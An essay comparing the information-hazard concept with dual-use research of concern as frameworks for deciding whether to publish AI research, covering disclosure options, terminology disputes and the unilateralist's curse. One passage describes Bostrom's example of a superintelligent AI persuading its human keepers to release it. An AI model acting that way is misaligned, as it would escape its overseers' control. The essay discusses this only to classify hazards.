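# Information hazards and dual-use research of concern: two ways of deciding which AI research to publish

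## The publication problem that both vocabularies address

Information hazards and dual-use research of concern are both ideas about research whose results could do harm. The first comes from philosophy and the second from US government oversight of biology. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both when they argue over whether to publish a result. Researchers in much of the field normally post their papers online, often with the code and data and sometimes with the trained model, so that others can check the work and build on it. This openness has wide benefits, and few people propose to give it up. The disputes are about results that might make the world more dangerous, starting with how many of those there are.

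### Why a researcher might hold a result back

One reason not to publish a paper is that someone could misuse it to hurt people. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, studies malicious programs that spread from machine to machine and adjust their behaviour as they go. The researchers acknowledge that the methods they needed to establish the threat could also help a criminal build or improve such a program.

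In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined what determines whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain from a paper only if they would not have got the knowledge some other way and are able to apply it. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the paper alerts them to a danger they had missed or points them to a remedy, and if the remedy works and is easy to spread. Software flaws usually meet those conditions, since engineers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. A flaw in master-key door locks, which a researcher published in 2003, did not, because the only complete cure was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI is less favourable to disclosure than software security is, though their framework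 leaves out benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

The other reason to withhold a result applies even if nobody would misuse it. The result may speed up AI development in general, which some researchers regard as a harm in itself. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on their safety. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes the two by their evidence, in that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. Those who worry about speed believe that a very powerful system is easier to build than one that is also aligned, and that far more people and money go into the easier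 task. On this view, every advance in capabilities leaves less time for alignment research, even if every reader of the paper means well. Somebody who expects alignment to be easy has much less reason to worry about speed.

Alignment research can itself produce this second effect, and the usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text is an unreliable assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The system then behaves more as people want, which is the aim of alignment research, but this also makes it a better product. Better products bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power and staff for the next, more capable system. *Alignment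 as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational alignment technique of the current era, used at all the leading laboratories.

Researchers dispute how large this side effect was. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued in an essay on its impact that the technique mattered little to companies' earnings at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Critics credit RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success and, through it, with a wave of investment in AI. The disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can test. Conjecture, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, treated Christiano's essay as an example of a dangerous argument, that pushing capabilities forward does little harm if others would soon do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe had already rejected the equivalent argument about misuse.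 They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, and to set aside the small difference that a single paper makes. That seems the better test for a norm, although it does not show that RLHF itself did damage.

A single alignment result can pose both dangers. A technique that gives fine control over a system's behaviour can also be used by someone with bad aims, so *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risk. "Dual-use", the older and broader term, describes research done for legitimate purposes whose results can also be used to do harm. The definition sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be, so a great deal of AI research qualifies.

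### The choices between full publication and silence

A researcher with a worrying result can publish some of the work and withhold the rest. An AI project usually produces several things that can be released separately: the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the data, the trained model and perhaps a tool that anyone can run. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these help different people. An unskilled attacker needs the tool, while a skilled one may need only the insight.

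Delay has the longest record in computing of any of the options. Security researchers who find a serious flaw in software generally tell its developers first and announce the flaw once they have had time to fix it, a practice known as responsible disclosure. In *Computer science's public safety question* (Axios, 2018), several experts suggested that other computer scientists could likewise wait until an effective countermeasure was ready. Delay works best when a countermeasure is on its way. It helps less with a danger like the master-key flaw, which has no cheap remedy, and it addresses researchers' fears of acceleration only if safety work advances in the meantime.

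Authors can also publish a finding but leave out the details that a wrongdoer would need. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how vulnerable AI search services are to manipulation through public posts. The team published its measurements but withheld its templates for generating the manipulative content. It argues that firms already sell support for this kind of manipulation, that the figures are more useful to defenders than to manipulators, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem is without them. This reasoning is plausible, but it comes from the people who wanted to publish. Omission also has limited effect, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, a paper without code is harder to apply but often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply.

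Outsiders often cannot tell whether an omission was deliberate. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents designed to attack computer systems. In 57% of them the researchers acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported any specific countermeasure against abuse. In 43% of the papers the researchers released no code and did not give security as the reason. Some may have withheld it out of caution, while others may simply not have bothered to release it.

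Managed access means releasing sensitive data, code or methods only to applicants whom a named body has checked. Unlike omission alone, it keeps a result open to scrutiny by other specialists. The team that studied computer worms drew up such access-control plans, had its work reviewed before publication and disclosed the results to the Government of Canada, while committing to making its test environment public. Managed access requires administrative work, because somebody has to run the checks, decide who qualifies and answer for mistakes. Controlled access is one of four levels in Navaie's "disclosure ladder", alongside full publication, publication with redactions and delayed release. Under the ladder, researchers who delay release must still announce at once that they are holding something back, and why.

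Private circulation is less formal. A researcher sends a document to a few colleagues she trusts not to share it, and no outside body vets anyone. This method is quick, and it is common among alignment researchers. But because it depends on personal acquaintance, newcomers and other outsiders seldom see the work, and fewer readers can find its errors.

The last option is not to do the work. Some researchers consider this the most important option, because a project whose results nobody could safely publish may have been a poor choice, and results that don't exist can't leak. Under its July 2026 policy, the United States Government (2026) takes this course for one class of biology by refusing to fund experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in certain specified ways.

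A researcher can publish next year what she withholds today, but she cannot recall what she has published, because readers have kept copies and remember the method. This is a reason to hesitate when in doubt, but not to withhold by habit, because secrecy also does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists information hazards, along with legal constraints and classified data, among the reasons why it is hard to assess how far AI helps people to make biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test systems on harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and considerable uncertainty remains about the size of the danger. Alignment research is also hard to assess, because few outsiders check it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.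 The sample was small and coded by one person, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, the field has so little outside checking that researchers should be wary of making it harder by withholding their work.

### Where the two vocabularies come from

The vocabulary of information hazards began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drafted *Information Hazards* in 2009 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and published it in a philosophy journal two years later. In the paper, Bostrom (2011) set out to list the ways in which true information can lead to harm, from weapon designs to spoiled film endings. He declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and said that anyone who wanted to draw policy conclusions would have to do that first. The idea's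 keenest readers were on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rational thinking, and the related Alignment Forum, where the short form "infohazard" is common. Convergence Analysis, in *What are information hazards?*, noted that many rationalists and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) know the concept and refer to it. Organisations that work on AI alignment also adopted the concept, and used the possible harms as a reason to keep particular results private.

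Dual-use research of concern (DURC) began as government policy. In March 2012 the US government told federal agencies that fund life sciences research to look for projects whose results others could directly misapply to cause a serious and widespread threat. A second policy, explained in NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC* (2014), gave parallel duties to the universities and other institutions where the research takes place. The concept's users were therefore biologists, research administrators and civil servants, who had to follow the rules whether or not they found it persuasive. Internationally, a 2022 World Health Organization framework, cited in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), spreads responsibility for biological risk among scientists, their institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations.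 A new US policy replaced the DURC policy in July 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), but people who write about AI still use the term.

Writers on AI sometimes combine the two traditions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, refers to the 2011 DURC controversy over H5N1 bird flu experiments and to Bostrom's later argument that some technology might let people cause catastrophic destruction with widely available materials. As a remedy, it proposes a range of "structured access" arrangements that would let outside researchers collaborate with these AI systems while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Combining the traditions is reasonable, but they were built for different purposes, and a writer who borrows from both can easily adopt a conclusion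 without the procedure or evidence that supported it.

### Three questions for both

The following sections compare the two vocabularies on three questions: what counts as dangerous, how much harm justifies a restriction, and who decides.

The two vocabularies differ sharply in what they cover. Bostrom's concept covers any true information whose spread may cause harm or enable it, by whatever route. The DURC policies applied only to the life sciences, and only to results that could be directly misapplied. For example, if the original research on RLHF hastened the arrival of dangerous AI systems, it was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. But it could not have been DURC, because it is not biology and because the harm would come through a long chain of products, investments and later research, without anyone having to misapply anything.

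A harm threshold is the likelihood, size and directness of harm at which a framework calls for review or restriction. Any workable scheme needs one, because any research could conceivably cause harm. NIH conceded that much life-sciences research has "some potential to be misused", and said that even the narrower DURC label did not by itself mean that scientists should abandon or conceal the work. Bostrom's catalogue has no threshold, which is reasonable for a catalogue but leaves researchers without a standard for choosing between posting a paper and deleting it.

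The decision to publish might rest with the individual researcher, her employer, a committee, a journal or the state. The DURC policies named a committee at each institution and gave the funding agency a role. The infohazard vocabulary came with no such arrangement, so the judgement often falls to whoever holds the result. Navaie's draft code for alignment research allows exceptions to openness for hazardous information. He recognised that without rules on who may grant an exception, on what criteria and with what accountability, a laboratory could use the word "infohazard" to hide whatever it preferred not to show.

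## What counts as an information hazard or an exfohazard

A laboratory can use the word "infohazard" to justify hiding things partly because the word covers so much. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This excludes harmful lies and errors, as well as harm done by issuing commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a neighbour. But it includes both information that hurts someone directly, as bad news does, and information that gives someone the means to hurt others.

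The definition also requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, as Convergence Analysis pointed out. But it wanted people to use the term only when they have some specific reason to expect harm, and suggested the weaker term "potential information hazard" for cases where they merely think a possible risk is worth bearing in mind. Without such a restriction, anyone could apply the label to all of biology, and it would no longer help researchers tell one result from another.

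### How information travels

Bostrom classified information hazards by the form in which the information travels, which he called the mode of transfer, and by the kind of harm that results. The first classification has six entries, and the second has 27, under headings such as adversarial risks, risks of irrationality and error, and risks from development. He meant readers to combine the two. If a paper includes code for breaking into a bank's computers, for instance, the code is a data hazard by its form and an enemy hazard by its effect.

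A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI the closest equivalent is a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anybody with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), which adapted Bostrom's types to machine learning, separates data hazards from "product hazards", software that people can use directly to do harm. A wrongdoer needs less skill to exploit a product hazard than a data hazard, the same difference Shevlane and Dafoe noted between a finished tool and an insight.

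An idea hazard is a general idea that can create a risk even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help others, because they learn that their own efforts could succeed. Suppose an AI laboratory demonstrates a model that solves problems no earlier model could, and reveals only the general approach used to train it. Rival laboratories now know which line of research to fund.

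Alignment researchers disagree about how dangerous ideas alone are. Some would share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues. Others reply that the field produces far more ideas than anyone can test, and that people usually ignore an idea unless it comes with strong evidence or a respected researcher backs it. If the second group is right, the hazard comes mostly from evidence that an idea works, so publishing a speculative blog post is much less dangerous than publishing the results of a successful experiment.

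An attention hazard arises when somebody draws notice to information that is already public. Bostrom reasoned that a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and that publicity about the most potent ones saves them the search. Defensive work can have the same effect, because a list of the worst vulnerabilities also shows attackers good targets. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* gives the example of publicising the idea that criminals could use voice cloning for phishing. It advises researchers to be very careful about discussing such uses with the media, but concedes that public concern may prompt someone to build defences.

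*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that large language models could enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. In their impact statement, the biosecurity researchers acknowledged that reporting this was a potential attention hazard. They published aggregated results without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back the development of safeguards. Their argument is stronger here than it would be for a new method of attack, since people were already using the models and could discover for themselves how much they helped.

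Secrecy can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Liu and Writer describe a case from 1945 in *Can knowledge hurt you*, an educational video script. That year, the United States published the Smyth report, a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. Between the first and second public editions, its editors deleted a few sentences about an effect that had nearly prevented the nuclear reactors at Hanford from operating. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and concluded that the effect was important. An AI laboratory that posts a paper and then withdraws it runs a similar risk.

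The other three modes matter less for research papers. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, such as a bad role model. A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. For instance, able researchers may avoid an important subject that attracts cranks because they fear for their reputations. An evocation hazard comes from how someone presents information, as when a vivid description stirs feelings that a dry one would not.

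### What kind of harm results

Information is an enemy hazard when it would strengthen someone who threatens us. If a bank publishes how its AI system detects fraud, fraudsters can change their behaviour to avoid detection. Bostrom's main examples are military. A country that invents a weapon may lose the design to spies and face the weapon in its next war, so it should ask whether it or its enemies would gain more from the weapon. He suggested that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do.

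He also argued that a country far ahead of its enemies could lose by moving faster. Suppose its secrecy can maintain a lead of only about one generation of weapons. Each new generation it invents then also moves the enemy forward by one, so the lead stays the same while both sides acquire more destructive weapons. A leading AI laboratory whose discoveries leak at a similar rate would be in the same position, even if it never published a paper.

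People can also be worse off because of what others know, even when nobody means them harm. Bostrom called this a competitiveness hazard, and one example is the risk that another firm will obtain a company's intellectual property. A company that hides a training method to protect its profits is therefore guarding against an information hazard in his sense, as is one that hides it for fear of a catastrophe. Readers cannot tell from the term alone which motive a company has.

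A development hazard arises when new knowledge gives people technical, organisational or economic abilities that can have bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. Research in quantum and particle physics, for example, laid the groundwork for the atomic bomb, although many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery. Bostrom included even medical advances that save infants' lives, because of the risk of overpopulation. He added that a development can carry such a risk and still be well worth pursuing.

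In AI, a method that halved the cost of training any model would be a development hazard if cheaper training brought dangerous systems sooner. The fear that RLHF sped up the whole field is a concern of this type. Bostrom conceded that the boundary between development and enemy hazards is vague and that one technology can pose both. They differ in whether the harm depends on a particular opponent. A government that restricts a method because a rival state would use it is worried about an enemy hazard, whereas a method that would make accidents or abuse more likely in anyone's hands is a development hazard.

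Bostrom's list also includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", his term for the threat that a program would pose through its own intelligence, whatever machinery it controlled at the start. His example is a superintelligent system that can only exchange text with its human keepers and persuades them to release it. The harm would come from the system's actions and could happen even if its builders had published nothing, so this hazard is different from the danger of publishing AI research, though readers can easily confuse the two.

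Bostrom put this entry in his table under information technology systems, but explained in the text that such risks mostly fall outside his category of information system hazards. The exceptions are cases such as a computer virus that infects an AI system. Otherwise, he treats AI like any other potentially dangerous technology, where the hazard comes from the knowledge that makes it possible. His relevant categories for deciding whether to publish an AI paper are therefore usually development hazard and enemy hazard.

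### What Bostrom left open

Bostrom set no harm threshold, did not say who should decide, and left policy aside. He did say that in many cases the best response is "no response", because information may be so beneficial that society invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after allowing for the hazards. When a response is needed, suppression is only one option. People can also put less effort into discovering certain things or, if the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, publish the rest.

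Bostrom sketched two possible responses at the end of his paper, without choosing between them, and only one included impeding some areas of knowledge. Later writers have sometimes credited him with more than this. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), for example, cites his paper for the claim that the hazards in some areas are so great that nobody should do the research.

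One response is for society to stop assuming that more knowledge is always better and consider which areas to promote, leave alone or obstruct. Bostrom thought that scholars were very likely to favour their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders should take part in the deliberations, and democratic processes might have more influence over the direction of research. The other response is to keep to free inquiry because of its past benefits and the dangers of curtailing it. Bostrom suggested that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness might itself be an information hazard. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions could destroy them.

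He was wary of secrecy and wrote that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on the culture of secrecy, in which access to deeper secrets confers status and is many insiders' main source of power. Outsiders therefore have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist that their dealings need protection from scrutiny.

Bostrom's warnings make it hard to choose who should judge AI research. The researchers who produced a result and their colleagues understand it best. They are inclined to think their own work worth promoting, but as members of an organisation they may gain from keeping it private. The warnings are a reason not to leave the decision to them alone, but Bostrom offered no alternative procedure. One attempt to fill this gap is Navaie's proposal for review committees that include someone unconnected with the study.

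### How the word acquired two meanings

On forums, "infohazard" also acquired a narrower meaning: information that harms the person who learns it. Fiction encouraged this use, as in David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), where a fractal image kills people who see it. Bostrom's list covers such cases, including spoilers, which ruin a film only for the person who hears them, but most of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not of this kind. Convergence Analysis treated the narrow meaning as a misunderstanding.

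Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, had heard some people use "infohazard" casually for dual-use research of concern in biology and others use it, in more esoteric conversations, for knowledge that harms the knower. Ray proposed keeping "infohazard" for Bostrom's broad concept and calling knowledge that harms the knower a "cognitohazard", a word borrowed from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction website. Liu and Writer report that Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave a lecture the same year in which he separated "direct" hazards, which harm the knower by their nature, from "external" ones, which allow someone to cause harm more generally. Between them he placed information that does harm by changing a state of mind, such as spoilers and temptations.

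Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and an early writer on AI alignment, proposed the opposite in July 2022. He wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake. He contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person and might be profitable, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. He thought the word had picked up strange and mystical associations from cases in which knowledge harms the knower, and he worried about also using it for the more mundane claim that information would be destructive if many people had it.

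He therefore needed another name for this second kind of information. He thought the best early suggestions were "malinfo" and "sociohazard", and he preferred the latter. A reader then suggested "outfohazard", a play on "info", which he liked better still, but his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", so he settled on that. An exfohazard is information that does not harm the person who learns it but harms others or society if it spreads.

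Several readers objected that Bostrom's paper had already defined "infohazard" and that a new definition would only confuse people. One added that people working in biodefence used the broad sense, and that the narrow one was quite uncommon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) supports the point about biodefence. It applies the term to experiments on mousepox and H5N1 influenza, out of concern that the results might help bad actors. Another reader objected to the word "hazard" itself, because the label looks like an attempt at manipulation when the person using it does not want protection from the information and only wants to keep it from others.

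The proposals differ mainly in which meaning keeps the old word:

| Proposed by | Information that harms the person who learns it | Information that harms others if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Information hazard | Information hazard |
| Ray | Cognitohazard | Infohazard, with no separate term |
| Sandberg | Direct or state-of-mind hazard | External information hazard |
| Yudkowsky | Infohazard | Exfohazard |

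None of them has become standard. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Conjecture still found "infohazard" underspecified, and almost six months after the post, a reader reported that most people were using the word as before. Some people concerned with AI risk use "exfohazard". But *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) uses "infohazards" in roughly Bostrom's sense, to mean the spread of potentially harmful information, including research findings.

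*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the term "information hazard" another use, applying it to sensitive information that a model leaks or correctly infers. This fits Bostrom's definition but poses a different problem from publishing a paper. A researcher can consider papers and datasets case by case before releasing them, but may not have that control over what a model reveals in conversation.

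### Taylor's argument that the word describes conflicts

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, had made a deeper criticism in December 2021. She argued that "infohazard" mainly describes conflicts of interest, and that people who use the word often conceal the conflict. Of the 33 types she listed from Bostrom's paper, she counted 12 that plainly involve an adversary and another nine that involve one in some situations, or at least involve people whose interests diverge. She admitted that this was not very strong evidence, because the selection of examples might be biased, so she added a theoretical argument. It starts from the standard result in decision theory that a rational agent cannot expect to lose by learning something.

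Suppose that a commuter can take the bus or the train, and that exactly one of them is late each morning, with equal probability. If she has to choose blindly, she arrives on time on half of the days. If she first learns which one is late, she is always on time. More generally, let *u*(*a*) be the value to her of taking action *a*, and let *m* be a fact that she could learn before she acts. Writing E for the average over everything she is uncertain about, the result is:

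E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*) | *m* ) ] ≥ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*) )

The left side is the value she can expect if she learns the fact and then takes the best action, and the right side is the value she can expect if she takes the best action without learning it. The left side cannot be smaller, because she is free to ignore the fact and do what she would have done anyway. A true fact may still mislead her in a particular case, but on average the gains from useful facts offset such losses.

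The result depends on strong assumptions. People are not perfectly rational, and some of their pleasures depend on ignorance, so spoilers and temptations can harm them. Taylor accepted that "self-infohazards", her term for information that harms the person who has it, might exist for these reasons. She considered them exceptions to the generally good advice to learn the truth.

Information does harm much more easily when people have opposing aims. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, a player who reveals which units she is building helps her opponent prepare. "Hazard" is an odd name for this information, since the opponent benefits from learning it. Taylor found it far harder to construct a case in which people with the same goal are all harmed by information. In her best attempt, two friends who cannot contact each other expect to meet at the only coffee shop they know. If both hear of a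 second shop that is about as good, they may go to different ones. This problem doesn't arise if the new shop is clearly better or clearly worse, because both friends will then choose the same one.

Taylor concluded that when someone calls information an infohazard, listeners should treat this as evidence of a conflict, which the speaker may be hiding. She was most suspicious when the speaker claimed to be protecting the listener. A cult leader, for example, may tell followers that they are not ready for certain knowledge, which leaves them without the information they need to judge that claim. She had rarely, if ever, heard of anyone who withheld such knowledge and regretted having learned it themselves. She advised working out who stands to lose from the secrecy.

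Yudkowsky replied that English already has the word "secret" for information that benefits the person who learns it and harms somebody else. He thought a technical term was worth having for the rarer case in which knowledge harms the knower, or in which a group's shared knowledge harms the whole group. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes secrets. She added that Nate Soares of MIRI had often used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets, although she had no reason to think that knowing them would harm anyone at MIRI. Yudkowsky was still grouping collective harm with harm to the individual, but by the following July he wanted a separate word for collective harm.

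Collective harm matters most for AI research. Someone who believes that faster progress could kill everybody fears for a paper's readers as well as for everyone else. Each laboratory may gain by using the paper's method, yet all of them may lose if they all use it. Taylor's argument does not exclude this, because the theorem it relies on concerns one agent making a decision alone. Her list of types also omits development hazard, which Bostrom defined as independent of any existing rivalry and which best describes this fear. Such information is also not an ordinary secret in Yudkowsky's sense, since the person who keeps it need not be protecting an advantage over the reader.

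Taylor's advice is still useful because people who share a goal can disagree about the danger. A researcher may withhold a method because they expect it to hasten a catastrophe, while a reader who would use the method does not expect this. When a commenter raised differences of belief, Taylor agreed that they have largely the same effects as differences of aim, especially when the beliefs are hard to test. In both cases, one person restricts what another can know because of a judgement the other rejects.

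The term "exfohazard" can also cover ordinary trade secrets. In a discussion of *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use*, one commenter suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets", so that people who found the idea of an exfohazard preposterous would take it seriously. Liu and Writer, conversely, count corporate trade secrets as exfohazards, together with knowledge that would make a rogue AI easier to build. This removes much of the distinction Yudkowsky wanted, because a leaked trade secret may harm only the firm that owned it and may well benefit the firm's customers.

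*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) assumes that nobody means any harm, and attributes the problems of secrecy to ordinary social dynamics and how people form beliefs. Its author favoured keeping dangerous ideas secret when he joined the alignment community, but changed his mind after seeing how the norms worked in practice. He would still generally withhold a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster, so his disagreement with supporters of secrecy is largely about how often such cases arise.

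### Whose harm the word refers to

Anyone who calls an AI paper an infohazard should be able to say whom it would harm. If it would harm the reader, the reader can decide whether to take the risk, which is why websites hide spoilers and put warnings on disturbing material. Very little AI research is dangerous in that way. If disclosure would harm only the organisation that holds the result, "secret" is the more honest word, and the organisation cannot claim to be protecting the public. The difficult cases are those where disclosure would harm other people. A content warning doesn't protect them, because the reader may gain from the knowledge while they bear the risk.

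Whether something counts as an information hazard also depends on the point of view. Bostrom gave the example of a criminal, for whom it is a hazard that the police might discover his hiding place. Bostrom declined to classify this as a risk in general, since it can be right for the police to arrest him. In AI, people may disagree even about who can be harmed. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* advises that a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, because others could copy the system and mistreat the copies. A reader who is certain that no AI system can be conscious would see no such hazard.

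*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) proposed that researchers should not pass on information a colleague considers an exfohazard, even if they think it harmless. The rule exempts people who already knew the information or later discover it themselves. Otherwise, anyone could stop them from discussing common knowledge by calling it an exfohazard. The rule makes it safer to confide a worrying idea to a colleague, but it also lets whoever first calls an idea dangerous decide whether people who learned of it only from her can share it.

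## Who decides when research is called an infohazard

Ruthenis's rule is one of several attempts by alignment researchers to settle who should judge whether a result is too dangerous to share. Bostrom and two colleagues later explained why leaving the decision to whoever holds the result is risky even if everyone means well.

### Why individual judgement fails

Suppose several laboratories independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if published. Each would publish only if it believed the world would benefit. All but one conclude that the method is too dangerous, but the last disagrees and posts it online, so the others' caution does not keep it from becoming public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people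 can act alone, they act too often, because whoever estimates the action's value most highly decides for everyone.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If the bidders' estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

The effect can be large. Imagine that ten researchers hold the same dangerous result, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten keep it private is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. There is therefore a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the probability *P* that at least one of them makes it is:

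*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Nobody in this example is reckless, since each researcher judges correctly nine times out of ten.

Bostrom and colleagues derived *p* from a simple model. Each person's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the error has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1 and publication has a true value of −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking publication beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four people thinks so is about half. The curse does little damage when a result is worth publishing, because someone will almost certainly recognise its value, but someone will nearly always misjudge a mildly harmful result.

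Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could start by sharing their evidence, although that may spread the information in dispute. A researcher who cannot consult the others can imagine that she is the most optimistic of them and ask whether she would still publish. In one version of the model, someone who alone holds a result should publish if her estimate is above zero. If two people hold it, each should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four hold it, only if her estimate is above 1. To use this method, a researcher must guess how many others have the result, which is hard when research is secret.

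People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publication, because that person's errors are as likely to favour secrecy as publication, but few people would accept this rule. A majority vote is more acceptable and more accurate. If any one of five researchers can publish alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the risk of a wrongful publication is 41%. If they vote, at least three must make this mistake, and the risk falls to about 0.9%.

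Bostrom and colleagues left open who should vote. The people able to take the action are easy to identify, but a vote among them may be skewed, since others may have chosen not to develop the capability because they thought it unwise. For instance, a vote among laboratories with the most advanced AI models would leave out researchers who had refused to build such models. There is also a moral case for including everyone the decision affects.

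A veto produces the opposite bias, towards secrecy, so requiring unanimity doesn't remove the curse. Suppose a result is worth publishing, all ten researchers have to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks publication is again 65%.

One objection to the principle is that people who defied their peers have sometimes done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues cited Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also thought that scholars of past ages may have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting their deference, whereas modern science rewards independence. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stressed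 that Bostrom and colleagues conceded the historical record to their critics, but they conceded only that it is "not at all clear" whether the principle would have made history go better. Ellsberg's case also has limited bearing on AI research, because he showed the public what its government was doing, while a researcher who posts a faster training method usually exposes no wrongdoing.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

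The figures of 65% and 0.9% both depend on people making their mistakes independently. Alignment researchers often don't, because many read the same forums, learn from the same few mentors and hold similar views about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. If such a view is wrong, it can mislead all of them at once.

Suppose that each person's 10% chance of error comes entirely from a shared belief. Either everyone is wrong or nobody is, so the chance that at least one of the ten publishes by mistake drops to 10%. But a majority vote among five people is also wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than one person deciding alone. The table includes an intermediate case, in which a shared belief has a 5% chance of misleading everyone and individual mistakes account for the rest of each person's 10%.

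| Source of each person's 10% risk of error | At least one of ten publishes wrongly | A majority of five votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mistakes only | 65% | 0.9% |
| Half shared belief, half individual mistakes | 45% | 5% |
| Shared belief only | 10% | 10% |

In the mixed case, the vote is wrong about six times as often as it would be if all mistakes were independent. Adding more voters barely helps, because they cannot outvote a mistake they all share.

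Members of a formal committee can share biases just as a circle of friends can. At US research institutions, flagged life-sciences projects are assessed by a committee called an institutional review entity (IRE). US policy has required an IRE to have at least five members, but five people with the same training may have the same blind spot. Bostrom and colleagues noted that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A group that decides whether to publish AI research should therefore include people who are likely to be wrong for different reasons, even if some of them know less about the subject.

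### Proposals for shared rules

A vote inside one organisation does not stop another from publishing the same result. In September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for a common policy on infohazards. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to settle these questions alone, because the answers depend on how AI progresses as well as on technical details. As far as she knew, any organisations that had internal rules did not share or coordinate them. She wanted the policy to cover criteria for publication, where to seek advice, and what to do with a result too dangerous to publish, including whom to show it to and whether to run experiments in secret.

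Kosoy thought researchers should publish most of their results, because she expected that no group would be able to build safe AI by itself for some time. She thought the case for secrecy would grow stronger if one group came close to doing so. She also accepted that some results might be worth publishing even if they hastened powerful AI, because they made a good outcome more likely.

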